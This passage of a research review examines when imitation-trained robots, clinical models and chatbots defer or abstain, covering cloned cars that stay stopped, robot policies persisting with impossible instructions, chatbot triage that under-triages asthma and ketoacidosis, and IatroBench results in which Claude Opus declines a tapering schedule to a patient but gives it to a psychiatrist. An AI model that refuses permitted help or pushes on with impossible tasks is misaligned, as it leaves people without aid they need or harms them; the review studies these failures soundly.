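where $R$ is the most that an episode can yield. The length $T$ doesn't appear, although $R$ may grow with it. The proof considers the chance that the two policies disagree at any point in an episode. Until they first disagree, both visit the same states, so that chance is the same whichever of them is in control. The bound stays free of $T$ only if the policy reuses the same parameters at every step, as most modern networks do. If the expert's actions vary at random and reward accrues at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with $T^2$.

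This result gives little assurance that a policy will defer when it should. If each of the worker's 20 stops saved a packing that would otherwise have been worthless, the average loss from never stopping would be 0.2% of $R$. After 10,000 demonstrations, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.35% of $R$, even with only two candidate policies, so a policy could miss every stop and still be within the bound. The theorem doesn't apply at all when the cameras don't show the worker's reasons for stopping, because no policy that relies only on the cameras can match the worker.

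Continuous movements are even harder to imitate. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when an imitator is a smooth function that returns one action for each situation, its error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. In their simulations, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and committing to several movements at a time helped further. Simple cloning can also avoid the problem if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough, which is a reason not to record only the tidiest packings.

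### The expert's limits and the imitator's

Suppose the imitator overcomes all of this and learns exactly when the worker stops. The worker stops to ask for help when the worker's own chance of a mistake, $p_{\text{expert}}(s)$, exceeds $c_{\text{ask}}/c_{\text{err}}$, the cost of asking divided by the cost of the mistake. The imitator should ask when its own chance of a mistake, $p_{\text{imitator}}(s)$, exceeds that ratio. If it copies the worker's stops, it bases the decision on the worker's chance of a mistake instead of its own.

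| | The imitator can handle the case | The imitator can't handle the case |
|---|---|---|
| **The expert can** | Both rightly go ahead: an intact carton | Missed deferral: a stiff flap that only the worker can hold down |
| **The expert can't** | Over-deferral: a fiddly insert that this worker hands over, but that the imitator learned from another worker | Both rightly defer: a crushed carton |

This argument assumes that the imitator copies when the worker stops better than it copies the worker's skill. If it also copied every movement perfectly, with the same sensors, it would have the same limits as the worker and would be right to stop at the same points. But the imitator is usually less skilled. Khanal, Kumar A V and Rana (2026), in *DISEIL*, cloned mostly scripted experts on five simulated tasks, and the resulting policies succeeded from 43% to 67% of starting positions. Those rates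 aren't typical, because they chose the number of demonstrations to put success near 50%. Still, the experts could do the tasks, so a perfect record of when they gave up would have flagged few of the policies' failures. Khanal and colleagues instead use the policy's own failures to decide what to demonstrate next.

In the packing example, suppose that each of the roughly 490 packings with an imitation error goes wrong and that the worker's 20 hard cases are also too hard for the imitator. Copying all of the worker's stops would then catch about 4% of the packings that needed help. Imitators can also lack the demonstrator's knowledge. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces miscalibration in cloned models to human demonstrators who may know more than the model does. A model can copy an expert's confident answer without acquiring the knowledge that justified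 the confidence.

Over-deferral should be less common in a pure imitator, because an expert who hands over a case doesn't show how to handle it. It becomes more likely when the record combines demonstrations from several workers with different strengths, or when the imitator has skills from earlier training.

For the same reason, copied deferral can be a useful proxy. Most cases that are too hard for the worker will also be too hard for an imitator trained on the worker, so the imitator should rarely stop unnecessarily, though it will miss many cases where it should stop. The proxy is more useful when the worker and the imitator have similar limits. An operator who sees only the arm's camera feed stops when the view is too poor to judge the carton, and the imitator should stop there too. A packer standing at the belt can look underneath the carton and carry on, so the packer's demonstrations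 wouldn't teach the imitator to stop when its camera view is poor.

Weihs and colleagues' experiments give this some indirect support. They trained students with a limited view to find a goal in a simple grid world, using teachers that could see different distances. Students learned the best policies from teachers whose view was closest to their own. The experiments measured success at the task, not deferral, but a teacher with a similar view is also more likely to be unsure in the same places as the student.

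An expert performs worse when it sees less. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) analyses this trade-off for language-model agents, and considers a compromise in which the informed expert has to stay close to what an uninformed one would do. On the packing line, the packer at the belt could call for help whenever the camera view alone wouldn't be enough to decide what to do. Those calls would mark the cartons that the imitator can't see well enough, but not the ones that it is too clumsy to pack.

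## Robots: what imitation-trained policies do outside their demonstrations

Imitation training doesn't determine what the packing arm will do with a carton unlike any in its demonstrations. In experiments, robots in unfamiliar situations have frozen, carried on with impossible tasks, and repeated failed movements. Most of these experiments tested policies that were already trained, and a few changed the training data.

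### Cars that stopped and stayed stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a scripted expert in a simulated town. Some of the cloned cars stopped, for instance at a red light, and never pulled away again. They counted a test drive as this kind of failure if the car was still for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of test drives that failed this way rose as the training data grew.

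Codevilla and colleagues trace this to the expert's recorded driving, in which a stationary car is almost always still stationary a moment later. The policy receives the car's speed as an input, so it can predict the expert's action well by linking low speed to no throttle, whatever the traffic light shows. The copycat problem, in which an imitator repeats the expert's last action, works in much the same way. Adding more hours of similar driving gave the policy more examples of waiting but little variety.

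To fix this, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which made it rely more on visible cues. In an unfamiliar town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a network with an explicit training signal for when to stop and go. This greatly reduced the problem, though a few cars still remained stopped at traffic lights.

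These cars stopped for an ordinary reason and then missed the cue to move off, rather than deferring. How readily a policy stops can also depend on chance. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. One collided with other vehicles more often, while the other ran out of time more often because it tended to stop even when there was no danger.

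### Carrying on with an impossible task

The opposite failure is common in current vision-language-action policies. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight released policies without retraining them. They changed the instructions for tasks from the LIBERO simulator so that no robot could carry them out. Some instructions contradicted themselves, and others named an absent object, described a false spatial relation or asked for something physically impossible. There were 1,413 such conflicts, each with two versions of the prompt. They paired every run with one in which the same policy attempted the original task from the same starting state.

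All eight policies completed the original task less often when the instruction was impossible, but many still completed it. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 94.5% of runs with possible instructions and still reached the original goal in 77.2% of runs with impossible ones. When the instruction contradicted itself, π0.5 reached the original goal in 93.8% of runs, almost as often as in the paired runs with possible instructions (95.0%). OpenVLA had the largest drop, from 78.7% to 22.5%.

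OpenVLA's low figure does not by itself show restraint, because a robot that tries and fumbles also fails to reach the goal. To tell the two apart, Hou and colleagues looked at pairs of runs in which a policy completed the possible task but failed the impossible one. In the impossible task, the arm still moved on average 59% to 74% as far towards the original object as it had in the possible one, depending on the policy, and the size of its movements fell by only 13% to 37%. They call this pattern "Failed Persistence", though individual runs varied widely and in some the policy did turn away from the original task.

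They also compared the paths of the arm. If $\bar d$ is the average distance between matched points on the two paths, the similarity score is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\bar d}{10\ \text{cm}}\right).$$

Over the first 20 actions, the average score for these failed runs ranged from 0.65 (a gap of about 4 cm) to 0.85 (about 2 cm). This is weaker evidence of persistence, because both runs start from the same position and an arm that barely moved could also score well.

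The benchmark can't show why the policies persist, because nobody changed the training data. Jang and colleagues' experiment, which added examples of holding still, is better evidence that missing examples matter.

Asking the policies to be careful didn't reliably help, and it disrupted useful work more than misguided work. In the second version of the prompt, Hou and colleagues told each policy to check whether the task made sense and to hold back if it didn't. With this prompt, π0-FAST reached the original goal 20.8 percentage points less often in impossible runs, but its success on possible tasks fell by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. One possible reason is that these policies learned from short commands, so a preamble about checking premises is unfamiliar to them.

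### Planners that guess

Prompting has a much larger effect on planners, which describe in words what a robot should do. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* tested finished vision-language models in this role. Their training covers a great deal of text and images besides robot demonstrations, so they aren't pure imitators of those demonstrations. Even the best model usually went ahead when it should have abstained.

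The default prompt asked for "what you would do to complete the task" and didn't mention abstaining. For a sample of 1,000 instructions, the researchers added a list of reasons to abstain and some worked examples to the prompt. The abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

This improvement is hard to interpret because the reasons in the new prompt closely matched the benchmark's categories, which showed the models in advance what the test would check. Every test instruction also called for abstention, so the test did not measure how much over-deferral the prompt caused. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that over-deferral could be substantial, although their policies produce movements instead of text.

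In the default results, the six main models abstained on average on 41.3% of instructions that named a missing object but only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects, such as "move the wooden block" when there are several blocks. When GPT-5.4 failed to abstain, it most often chose one candidate and carried on (964 cases). Extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4 Mini, which abstained on 14.2% of instructions with reasoning switched off and 9.8% at the highest setting, perhaps because more deliberation produced more workarounds.

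Some of these guesses may be reasonable, since moving the wrong wooden block could be a smaller problem than interrupting someone, but the benchmark counts every guess as a failure.

### A navigator that can answer "not found"

One remedy is to give a robot an explicit way to decline and many examples of when to use it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLN-NF* for robots that search simulated buildings for an object. They started with ordinary instructions, such as going to the laundry room and turning off the exhaust fan. A language model replaced the object with something that wasn't in the room, such as a stool, and an image detector checked that it was absent. The training set had 2,362 possible instructions and as many impossible ones.

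Su and colleagues added a NOT-FOUND option to DUET, an existing navigator that learns by imitation. In buildings it had never seen, DUET reached the right room in 53.8% of episodes, and in 33.8% it both reached the room and gave the right verdict. So when it reached the room, its verdict was right about 63% of the time. Random guessing would be right about half the time, because half the test instructions were impossible. A shortage of NOT-FOUND examples can't explain this weak result, since half the training instructions called for that answer.

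According to Su and colleagues, this kind of training encourages a navigator to give up too early, because many search routes are reasonable and nothing in the data signals that a search is finished. The way they generated the example searches helps explain why. If the instruction mentions a landmark, as in "beside the chair", a program visits every spot from which the original object is visible and then stops. The navigator doesn't know where those spots are, and its instruction no longer names the original object. Without a landmark, the program usually stops once it has seen everything on a list of the room's objects, which the navigator doesn't have either. The right moment to answer NOT-FOUND therefore depends on information the navigator lacks.

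There is little direct evidence that DUET abstained too early. Su and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy example, but they don't report how often DUET wrongly answered NOT-FOUND. They didn't train versions on data with different shares of impossible instructions. DUET saw 69.5% of the objects in the target room on average, which is consistent with stopping early.

The paper's own system, ROAM, uses DUET to reach the room and a language model to search it. One version saw 82.1% of the objects, reached the room in 58.6% of episodes, and did so with the right verdict in 37.6%. Once in the room, it was right about 64% of the time, hardly more often than DUET, so a more thorough search evidently wasn't enough to fix the verdicts. When this version answered NOT-FOUND for an object that was present, 55.7% of the errors came from failing to reach the room, 31.0% from problems recognising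 objects, and only 13.3% from poor control of the search.

The scoring rule in *VLN-NF* is useful in its own right, because it rewards a verdict only if the robot has looked for evidence. It is equivalent to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,D_i\,C_i\,\min\left(\frac{p_i}{\ell_i},\frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right).$$

For episode $i$, $R_i$ is 1 if the robot reaches the room and 0 otherwise, and $D_i$ is 1 if its verdict is right and 0 otherwise. $C_i$ is the share of the room's objects the robot sees, $p_i$ is the length of its search, and $\ell_i$ is the length of the reference search. A robot that answers NOT-FOUND as soon as it enters has $p_i=0$ and scores zero, even if it is right. DUET scored 4.2% and this version of ROAM scored 6.1%.

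### After a slip

Robots also encounter situations outside their demonstrations during ordinary tasks, for example when a grasp fails. *FoRe* (2026) describes policies that then continue as if the robot were holding the object. A likely reason is that the arm's joint positions after a failed grasp resemble those in demonstrations of carrying, so the policy outputs the next carrying movement.

*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes the winning entry in a 2025 contest of simulated household tasks. The team reports that its training data was very clean and contained no recoveries. When the gripper closed on empty air, the robot often got completely stuck, because the data contained almost no examples of reopening it. The team added a handwritten rule that opened the gripper if it was closed at a stage of the task where it had never been closed in the demonstrations.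 This roughly doubled success on selected tasks where failed grasps were common, without any change to the training data.

A robot that can choose between skills can still fail if none of them fits the situation. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning*, divided 12 scripted demonstrations of each simulated task into skills and had a language model choose which skill to run next. When they moved objects outside the demonstrated range, this system succeeded in 50% of runs, compared with 10% for a single policy trained on whole tasks. Its failures commonly followed a dropped object, a drawer pushed shut or a skill started from an unfamiliar state. They point out that the demonstrations contained no recoveries and that the system had no skill for going back to a lost object. They didn't test how many of the failures could be prevented by adding such demonstrations.

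In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of adding to a robot's demonstrations. In one task, a real robot sorted cubes into containers scattered over a table, and it struggled with positions that the demonstrations had seldom covered. Starting with 25 demonstrations, they added either 25 more full demonstrations or 25 shorter corrections, which an operator recorded by taking over when the robot got into difficulty. The robot succeeded 64% of the time with the corrections and 40% with the extra full demonstrations. On another task, putting a disk onto a pole, the figures were 86% and 60%.

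Each figure comes from 50 trials. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers fine-tuned the existing policy on the corrections but trained a new one on the full demonstrations. Still, the gains on the real robot are large. The corrections also took less time to record and revealed gaps that Yan and colleagues hadn't expected. They designed the disk task to test precise insertion, but the robot had more trouble picking up the disk. With the corrections, it picked up the disk in 90% of trials, compared with 68% after more full demonstrations. A team that tried to guess the missing cases in advance might have recorded more insertions.

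### Does pretraining supply recovery?

Large robot policies learn from many tasks before engineers fine-tune them on a new one, so they could pick up ways of recovering that the new demonstrations lack. There is some evidence for this. After training on 50 tasks, the contest team's policy in rare cases reopened its gripper without any explicit examples of doing so, but this barely improved overall success.

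Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, fine-tuned four policies on the same 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks. They ran each policy 20 times per task on a real, low-cost robot arm and counted a recovery when the policy resumed progress on the task after a failure without human help.

| Policy | Vision-language pretraining | Tasks completed | Recoveries | Failed runs that carried on as if a failed step had worked | Failed runs with repeated, fruitless movements |
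|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | No | 34% | 2 of 31 | 98% | 92% |
| SmolVLA | Yes | 33% | 1 of 31 | 70% | 94% |
| Wall-X | Yes | 51% | 8 of 39 | 62% | 100% |
| π0.5 | Yes | 56% | 8 of 26 | 46% | 91% |

Two of the pretrained policies recovered more often than ACT, but SmolVLA did no better. The policies also differ in size and design, so pretraining may not explain the difference. The counts are small, and each policy had to recover from its own mistakes, which may not have been equally hard to recover from. Six of π0.5's eight recoveries came when it was packing snacks into a box, and it never recovered in its eight chances when sorting coloured blocks.

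Pretraining data may have the same gaps as the demonstrations. *Recova* (2026) notes that most training data for vision-language-action policies consists of successful runs from standard starting positions. OpenVLA-OFT, also a pretrained policy, struggled when Liu and colleagues started it from failure states. On this evidence, pretraining can make recovery more likely, but developers can't rely on it.

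### Retrying without knowing when to give up

A robot that is good at recovery, which means getting back to a state from which it can finish the task, may still fail to judge when it should stop trying alone and defer. In Yu and Qiu's test, more than 90% of each policy's failed runs included repeated movements that made no real progress. π0.5 had the highest recovery rate, but 91% of its failed runs contained such loops.

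Suppose the packing arm can grip 90% of cartons, with a 60% chance of success on each try, and can never grip the other 10%. The chance that the first try works is 54%. After three failures, the carton is probably one the arm can't grip, and the chance that the next try works falls to 22%. After five failures, it is 5%. Whether the arm should try again or call someone therefore depends on how many times it has already failed.

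A policy that receives only the current image can't count its failed attempts. If the carton looks the same after every failed grip, the policy has no basis for acting differently on the sixth try. A record of its recent actions would supply the count, but would also make it easier for the policy to copy its previous action (the copycat problem). An engineer could instead count the attempts outside the policy or use a separate failure detector to detect loops.

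Recordings of successful recoveries don't teach a robot when to give up. If every recorded retry eventually works, the imitator never sees anyone decide to stop. Yan and colleagues' corrections have a similar gap, because the operator decides when to take over and the robot learns only what to do next. *Recova* turns to people when no suitable recovery is available, but uses their demonstrations to expand what the robot can recover from. A robot would also need examples of justified stops, which might include some of the rescues that operators abandoned in *FailPoint-X*.

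## Clinical decision support: records shaped by the clinicians who stepped in

A recording of a robot dropping an object usually shows the object on the floor, but the record of a deteriorating hospital patient often ends with a recovery because clinicians stepped in. A model that learns from many such records can rate the patients who needed rescuing as safe.

Many clinical models predict an outcome, such as death, instead of copying what a clinician did. They still depend on clinicians' actions, because those actions affected which outcomes occurred and which were recorded.

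### Rescued patients who look safe

Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a model that learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so clinicians had treated these patients aggressively, and fewer of them died.

Some invented numbers show how this happens. Say that 4% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they get intensive treatment and 20% die if they don't, and that clinicians treat 90% of them intensively. The death rate in the records is then

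$$0.9\times 4\%+0.1\times 20\%=5.6\%.$$

If 10% of the other pneumonia patients die, a model that fits the records perfectly will rank the asthma patients as safer. That forecast is correct as long as clinicians keep treating them the same way. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, the relevant figure would be 20%. More records from the same hospital would only make the 5.6% estimate more precise.

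*Treatment censoring* occurs when timely treatment prevents the event that would have marked a patient as high-risk. Dyagilev and Saria (2015) explain in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* that the learning algorithm therefore gives a low score to the symptoms that prompted the treatment. Clinicians who rely on the score may stop treating those symptoms.

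Their proposed remedy is to learn from comparisons instead of outcomes. Clinicians often find it hard to put a number on how ill a patient is, but easy to judge which of two patients is worse. If $x$ is a list of a patient's measurements, the simplest version learns weights $w$ for a severity score $w^\top x$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2+\frac{\lambda_O}{|O|}\sum_{(i,j)\in O}\max\{0,\,1-w^\top(x_i-x_j)\}+\frac{\lambda_S}{|S|}\sum_{(k,k+1)\in S}\left[\frac{w^\top(x_{k+1}-x_k)}{t_{k+1}-t_k}\right]^2.$$

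The first term keeps the weights small. The set $O$ contains pairs in which state $i$ is worse than state $j$, and the middle term penalises a score that puts them in the wrong order or too close together. The set $S$ contains consecutive measurements of the same patient at times $t_k$ and $t_{k+1}$, and the last term penalises sudden jumps in the score between them. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the three terms.

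Dyagilev and Saria tested this on an invented disease in which either a patient's temperature or their white-cell count climbs until the patient dies or receives treatment. They varied the treatment patterns and measured how well each score predicted deaths using the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient who dies above a randomly chosen one who survives. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

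| Treated in the training data | Treated in the test data | AUC, learning from deaths | AUC, learning from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| High temperature, occasionally | High temperature, occasionally | 0.978 | 0.990 |
| High temperature, often | Nobody | 0.769 | 0.973 |
| High temperature, often | High white-cell count, often | 0.510 | 0.978 |

The score trained on deaths worked well until treatment changed, and was almost useless in the last row. But the simulation overstates how well the alternative would work, because real comparisons would be less reliable than these, which came from a rule based on the same two measurements that determine who dies.

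For real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Dyagilev and Saria generated the comparisons from a published guideline with four stages of severity. On average, they could use it to grade less than 40% of a patient's entries. Clinicians' actions still influenced the comparisons, because the most severe stage requires low blood pressure despite substantial fluid treatment. The learned scores ranked the stages better than three scores widely used in intensive care, but both the training comparisons and the correct answers for this test came from the guideline.

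### Outcomes that nobody observed

With treatment censoring, the record still contains an outcome, but treatment has changed it. Other decisions leave no outcome at all, as when a doctor doesn't order a blood test and nobody learns what it would have shown.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) analyse this problem of *selective labels* in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Let $X$ be the information in the record, $Y$ the test result, and $D=1$ the decision to order the test. A model that learns from the available results estimates $P(Y\mid X,D=1)$ instead of $P(Y\mid X)$. It predicts how often the test is positive among patients doctors chose to test, which may be a poor guide to how often it would be positive among the others.

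Statisticians often correct for this by giving each tested patient a weight of $1/P(D=1\mid X)$. If doctors test one in 50 patients of a certain kind, each of those tested counts 50 times. This correction requires doctors to test some patients of every kind, a condition called *positivity*. It also fails if doctors choose whom to test using relevant information that the record lacks, such as how a patient looks.

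Skilled doctors are especially likely to violate positivity. If they can confidently rule out a disease in some group, they never test anyone in it, so there are no tested patients from that group to give extra weight to. The model then has to extrapolate from other patients, much as an imitator does where it has no demonstrations.

### Learning from experts who agree

When experts always make the same decision, that agreement may itself be informative. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, use it to fill in some of what the outcomes leave out. Their method has four steps:

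1. Train a model to predict the expert's decision $D$ from $X$. Every case has a recorded decision, so selective labels don't affect this step.
2. Find the cases for which the model gives one decision a probability above, say, 95%. If its probabilities are accurate, experts nearly always decide these cases the same way.
3. Check that the agreement involves several experts. One doctor may see most patients of a certain kind, so the method estimates how much each prediction would change if that doctor's cases counted slightly more. It excludes cases in which one or a few people have too much influence.
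4. Use the experts' decision as the label in the remaining consistent cases and the observed outcome everywhere else. Then train the final model on these combined labels.

In another version, the model defers to a human on the consistent cases and specialises in the others. This reverses the usual rule that a model defers when it is unsure. It makes sense if experts handle the consistent cases well and the recorded outcomes don't capture what matters about them.

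De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on real vital signs from an emergency department, with 20 simulated experts deciding which patients needed priority. Some patients who needed priority were never admitted to hospital, so a model that learned only from admissions missed part of the need and had an AUC of 0.796. Combined labels raised the AUC to about 0.86, even when the experts often made mistakes about one group of patients.

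The benefit depends on how often experts agree. On real data from a child-abuse hotline, the simpler method in the 2018 paper did not change overall performance, probably because few decisions to drop a case were predictable enough to use. The 2021 method improved precision on high-risk hotline cases that the usual outcome label missed.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. In one simulation, all 20 experts denied priority to every woman. The model trained on the combined labels learned to do the same, and its AUC fell to 0.602, compared with 0.795 for learning from admissions alone. When every expert instead turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, the AUC was 0.807, because those decisions were too inconsistent for the method to copy.

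The records alone can't show whether unanimous experts are right. If no clinician ever calls a specialist about a certain complaint, the data looks the same whether they are justifiably confident or mistaken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the combined labels change the rate at which the model selects each group. The gap in selection rates between women and men shifted by 0.588 in the simulation that failed and by 0.104 to 0.210 in the other biased simulations. A large shift is a reason to investigate, but it could also mean that the experts have corrected a bias in the outcome data.

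### Sepsis doses that few patients received

Komorowski and colleagues (2018) used intensive-care records to learn how to treat sepsis, not just to predict risk. Their system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. It uses reinforcement learning, which searches for the actions that lead to the best outcomes. Unlike imitation learning, this method can depart from clinicians' usual choices and recommend treatments that few similar patients received.

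In a hypothetical group of patients, the chance of survival is 80% at every dose. A common dose is given to 1,000 patients, and about 800 survive. Ten unusual doses are given to four patients each. The chance that all four survive is 41% for any one of these doses, and 99.5% for at least one of the ten. A learner that picks the dose with the highest survival rate will therefore almost certainly pick an unusual one, although it is no better than the rest. In real records, clinicians also tend to give unusual doses to unusual patients, and the reasons may not be in the data.

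It is also hard to tell from old records whether such a policy would improve survival. Gottesman and colleagues (2018), using sepsis as their example, warned that these evaluations can depend on a small number of patients whose clinicians happened to do what the policy recommends. If clinicians agree with the policy on half of all decisions, independently each time, only one patient in 1,024 gets the recommended dose ten times in a row, or about ten patients in a database of 10,000.

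A more cautious system could recommend only doses that enough similar patients have received, and leave the decision to the clinician when no dose qualifies. That would avoid the lucky doses in this example, but it wouldn't remove the bias from unrecorded reasons for treatment.

### Chatbots and slow-building emergencies

Medical chatbots learn largely from text rather than tables of patient outcomes, so treatment censoring may have little to do with their mistakes. But when a chatbot tells somebody whether to stay at home or go to hospital, it is deciding whether to defer. *Under-triage*, which means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, is a missed deferral or a late one.

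*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool days after its launch. The researchers wrote 60 short patient descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a barrier to care, which gave 960 responses. Half of the descriptions had a single correct answer. On these, the tool was right for 35% of patients who could stay at home, 93% of those who should see a doctor within weeks, 77% of those who needed one within 24 to 48 hours, and 48% of those who needed an emergency department, under-triaging the rest of the emergencies.

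That 52% is 33 of 64 responses, from only two medical scenarios. The tool under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a further test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, it made no such errors in 128 responses, so the rate across all six scenarios was 17%. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the problem lay in more complicated cases with an "element of time". In one asthma case, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

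In the study's published peer reviews, one reviewer suggested that the tool did badly on the mildest and most urgent cases because such cases are rare in training data. The researchers added this to their paper as a possible explanation, but nobody tested it. The tool's perfect results on textbook emergencies are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, since a stroke is as urgent as an asthma attack. But textbook descriptions of strokes may be common in the training data even if urgent cases in general are rare.

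Missing information may also have made the tool more cautious. It correctly assessed 66% of the patients who could stay at home when it had test results and vital signs, but 5% without them.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was a "misleading reflection" of how the tool performs in practice. The prompt did rule out one form of deferral by telling the tool to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first.

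Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the basic version of each vignette, without the 16 variations. On the vignettes for asthma and ketoacidosis, the under-triage rate depended heavily on the format:

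| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Every free-text answer from the models that was scored as under-triage advised same-day care, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketone levels at once, and to go to an emergency department if these were high or the patient couldn't check them. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report. This is a reasonable way to handle missing information, but a test that ends after one message can't show what happens when the patient replies.

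The format doesn't explain everything. When the asthma case omitted test results, the models recommended an emergency department in only 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt, and less often in the other formats. A clinician who checked some of the answers doubted that the case required an emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic version, which is a fairer comparison for the table than 52%.

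A chatbot's stated confidence seems to be a poor guide to when it should defer to a human. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged. Deferring to a human only when confidence was low would have caught none of these errors.

### Advice that leaves something out

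Doctors who consult a language model also need it to mention the test or referral they haven't thought of. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient. In the latest version, which covers 20 language models and four clinical search-based tools, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%.

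In more than 80% of the severe errors, the system left out something the patient needed. Not all of these omissions were missed deferrals, since the missing item could be a drug or a blood test. General-purpose models did better with a prompt that encouraged complete answers, so some of the omissions didn't come from a lack of knowledge.

The benchmark also includes only cases in which a doctor had already decided to ask a specialist, so it can't test whether a model would recognise which patients need one.

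*MedAbstain* (2026) tests whether models abstain when they should on medical multiple-choice questions. Even accurate models often answered when they should have abstained. Adding an explicit option to abstain made them abstain more often, but larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. Part of the problem is that the usual format has no option to abstain, like a robot that has no stop action.

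### Referrals that the patient can't use

A model can also defer too readily and send patients to help they can't get. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years and has ten days of pills left. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, a new one has no appointments for six weeks, and the family doctor won't prescribe the drug. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a tapering schedule.

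Claude Opus declined to give a schedule in all five graded responses, though it warned about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. It evidently had the information, because it provided a schedule all five times when the question came from a psychiatrist with such a patient.

There were some grounds for declining. The benchmark's model answer treats a ten-day plan as an incomplete emergency measure, too short for a safe full taper, and the patient hadn't yet tried some of the suggested sources of a prescription, such as urgent care. The responses to the patient scored 2 on the benchmark's 0-to-4 scale for harm from omissions. A score of 3 is for sending people to resources they have said they can't access.

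Over 22 pairs of questions like these, the five models that Gringras could compare scored on average 0.38 points worse with patients than with doctors. Claude Opus graded the answers, including its own. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the average gap was 0.22 points, and the gap for Claude Opus was 0.06. The paired questions also differ in wording and clinical detail, so the gap may not be entirely due to who is asking.

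Scoring rules can hide this kind of over-deferral. Of 551 responses in which the first grader found some harm from omission, Gemini 3 Flash scored 87% as harmless. Gringras traces the disagreement to Gemini's scoring instructions, which cap a refusal's score at 1 if it refers the user to help they can act on. Two physicians who followed the same instructions agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so replacing the grader wouldn't solve the problem.

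Gringras suggests that models withhold advice because their training penalises harmful statements much more than harmful omissions. If so, models with more safety training might show a larger gap between patients and doctors. The study found no such pattern, but five models are too few to rule it out, and they differ in many ways besides safety training.

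## Language models fine-tuned mostly on answers

Chatbots start out as *base models*, which learn from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. A base model may follow a question with more questions, because some of that text consists of lists of questions, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains. Developers therefore continue the training on questions and instructions paired with written answers, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*. If almost every question in this data has an answer, the model is trained on few examples of anyone declining to answer or asking what the question means.

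### Learning to attempt an answer

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning applied to text. The situation is the question plus whatever the model has written of its answer so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a question $x$ and a written answer of $L$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j}).$$

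*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) uses the same loss on examples that include clarifying questions, so any preference for answering over asking comes from the examples rather than the formula.

Suppose that every question in the data has an answer, and that one of them concerns a fact the model has never met. The probability that the model gives to the written answer is

$$p(\text{written answer})=p(\text{attempt})\times p(\text{written answer}\mid\text{attempt}).$$

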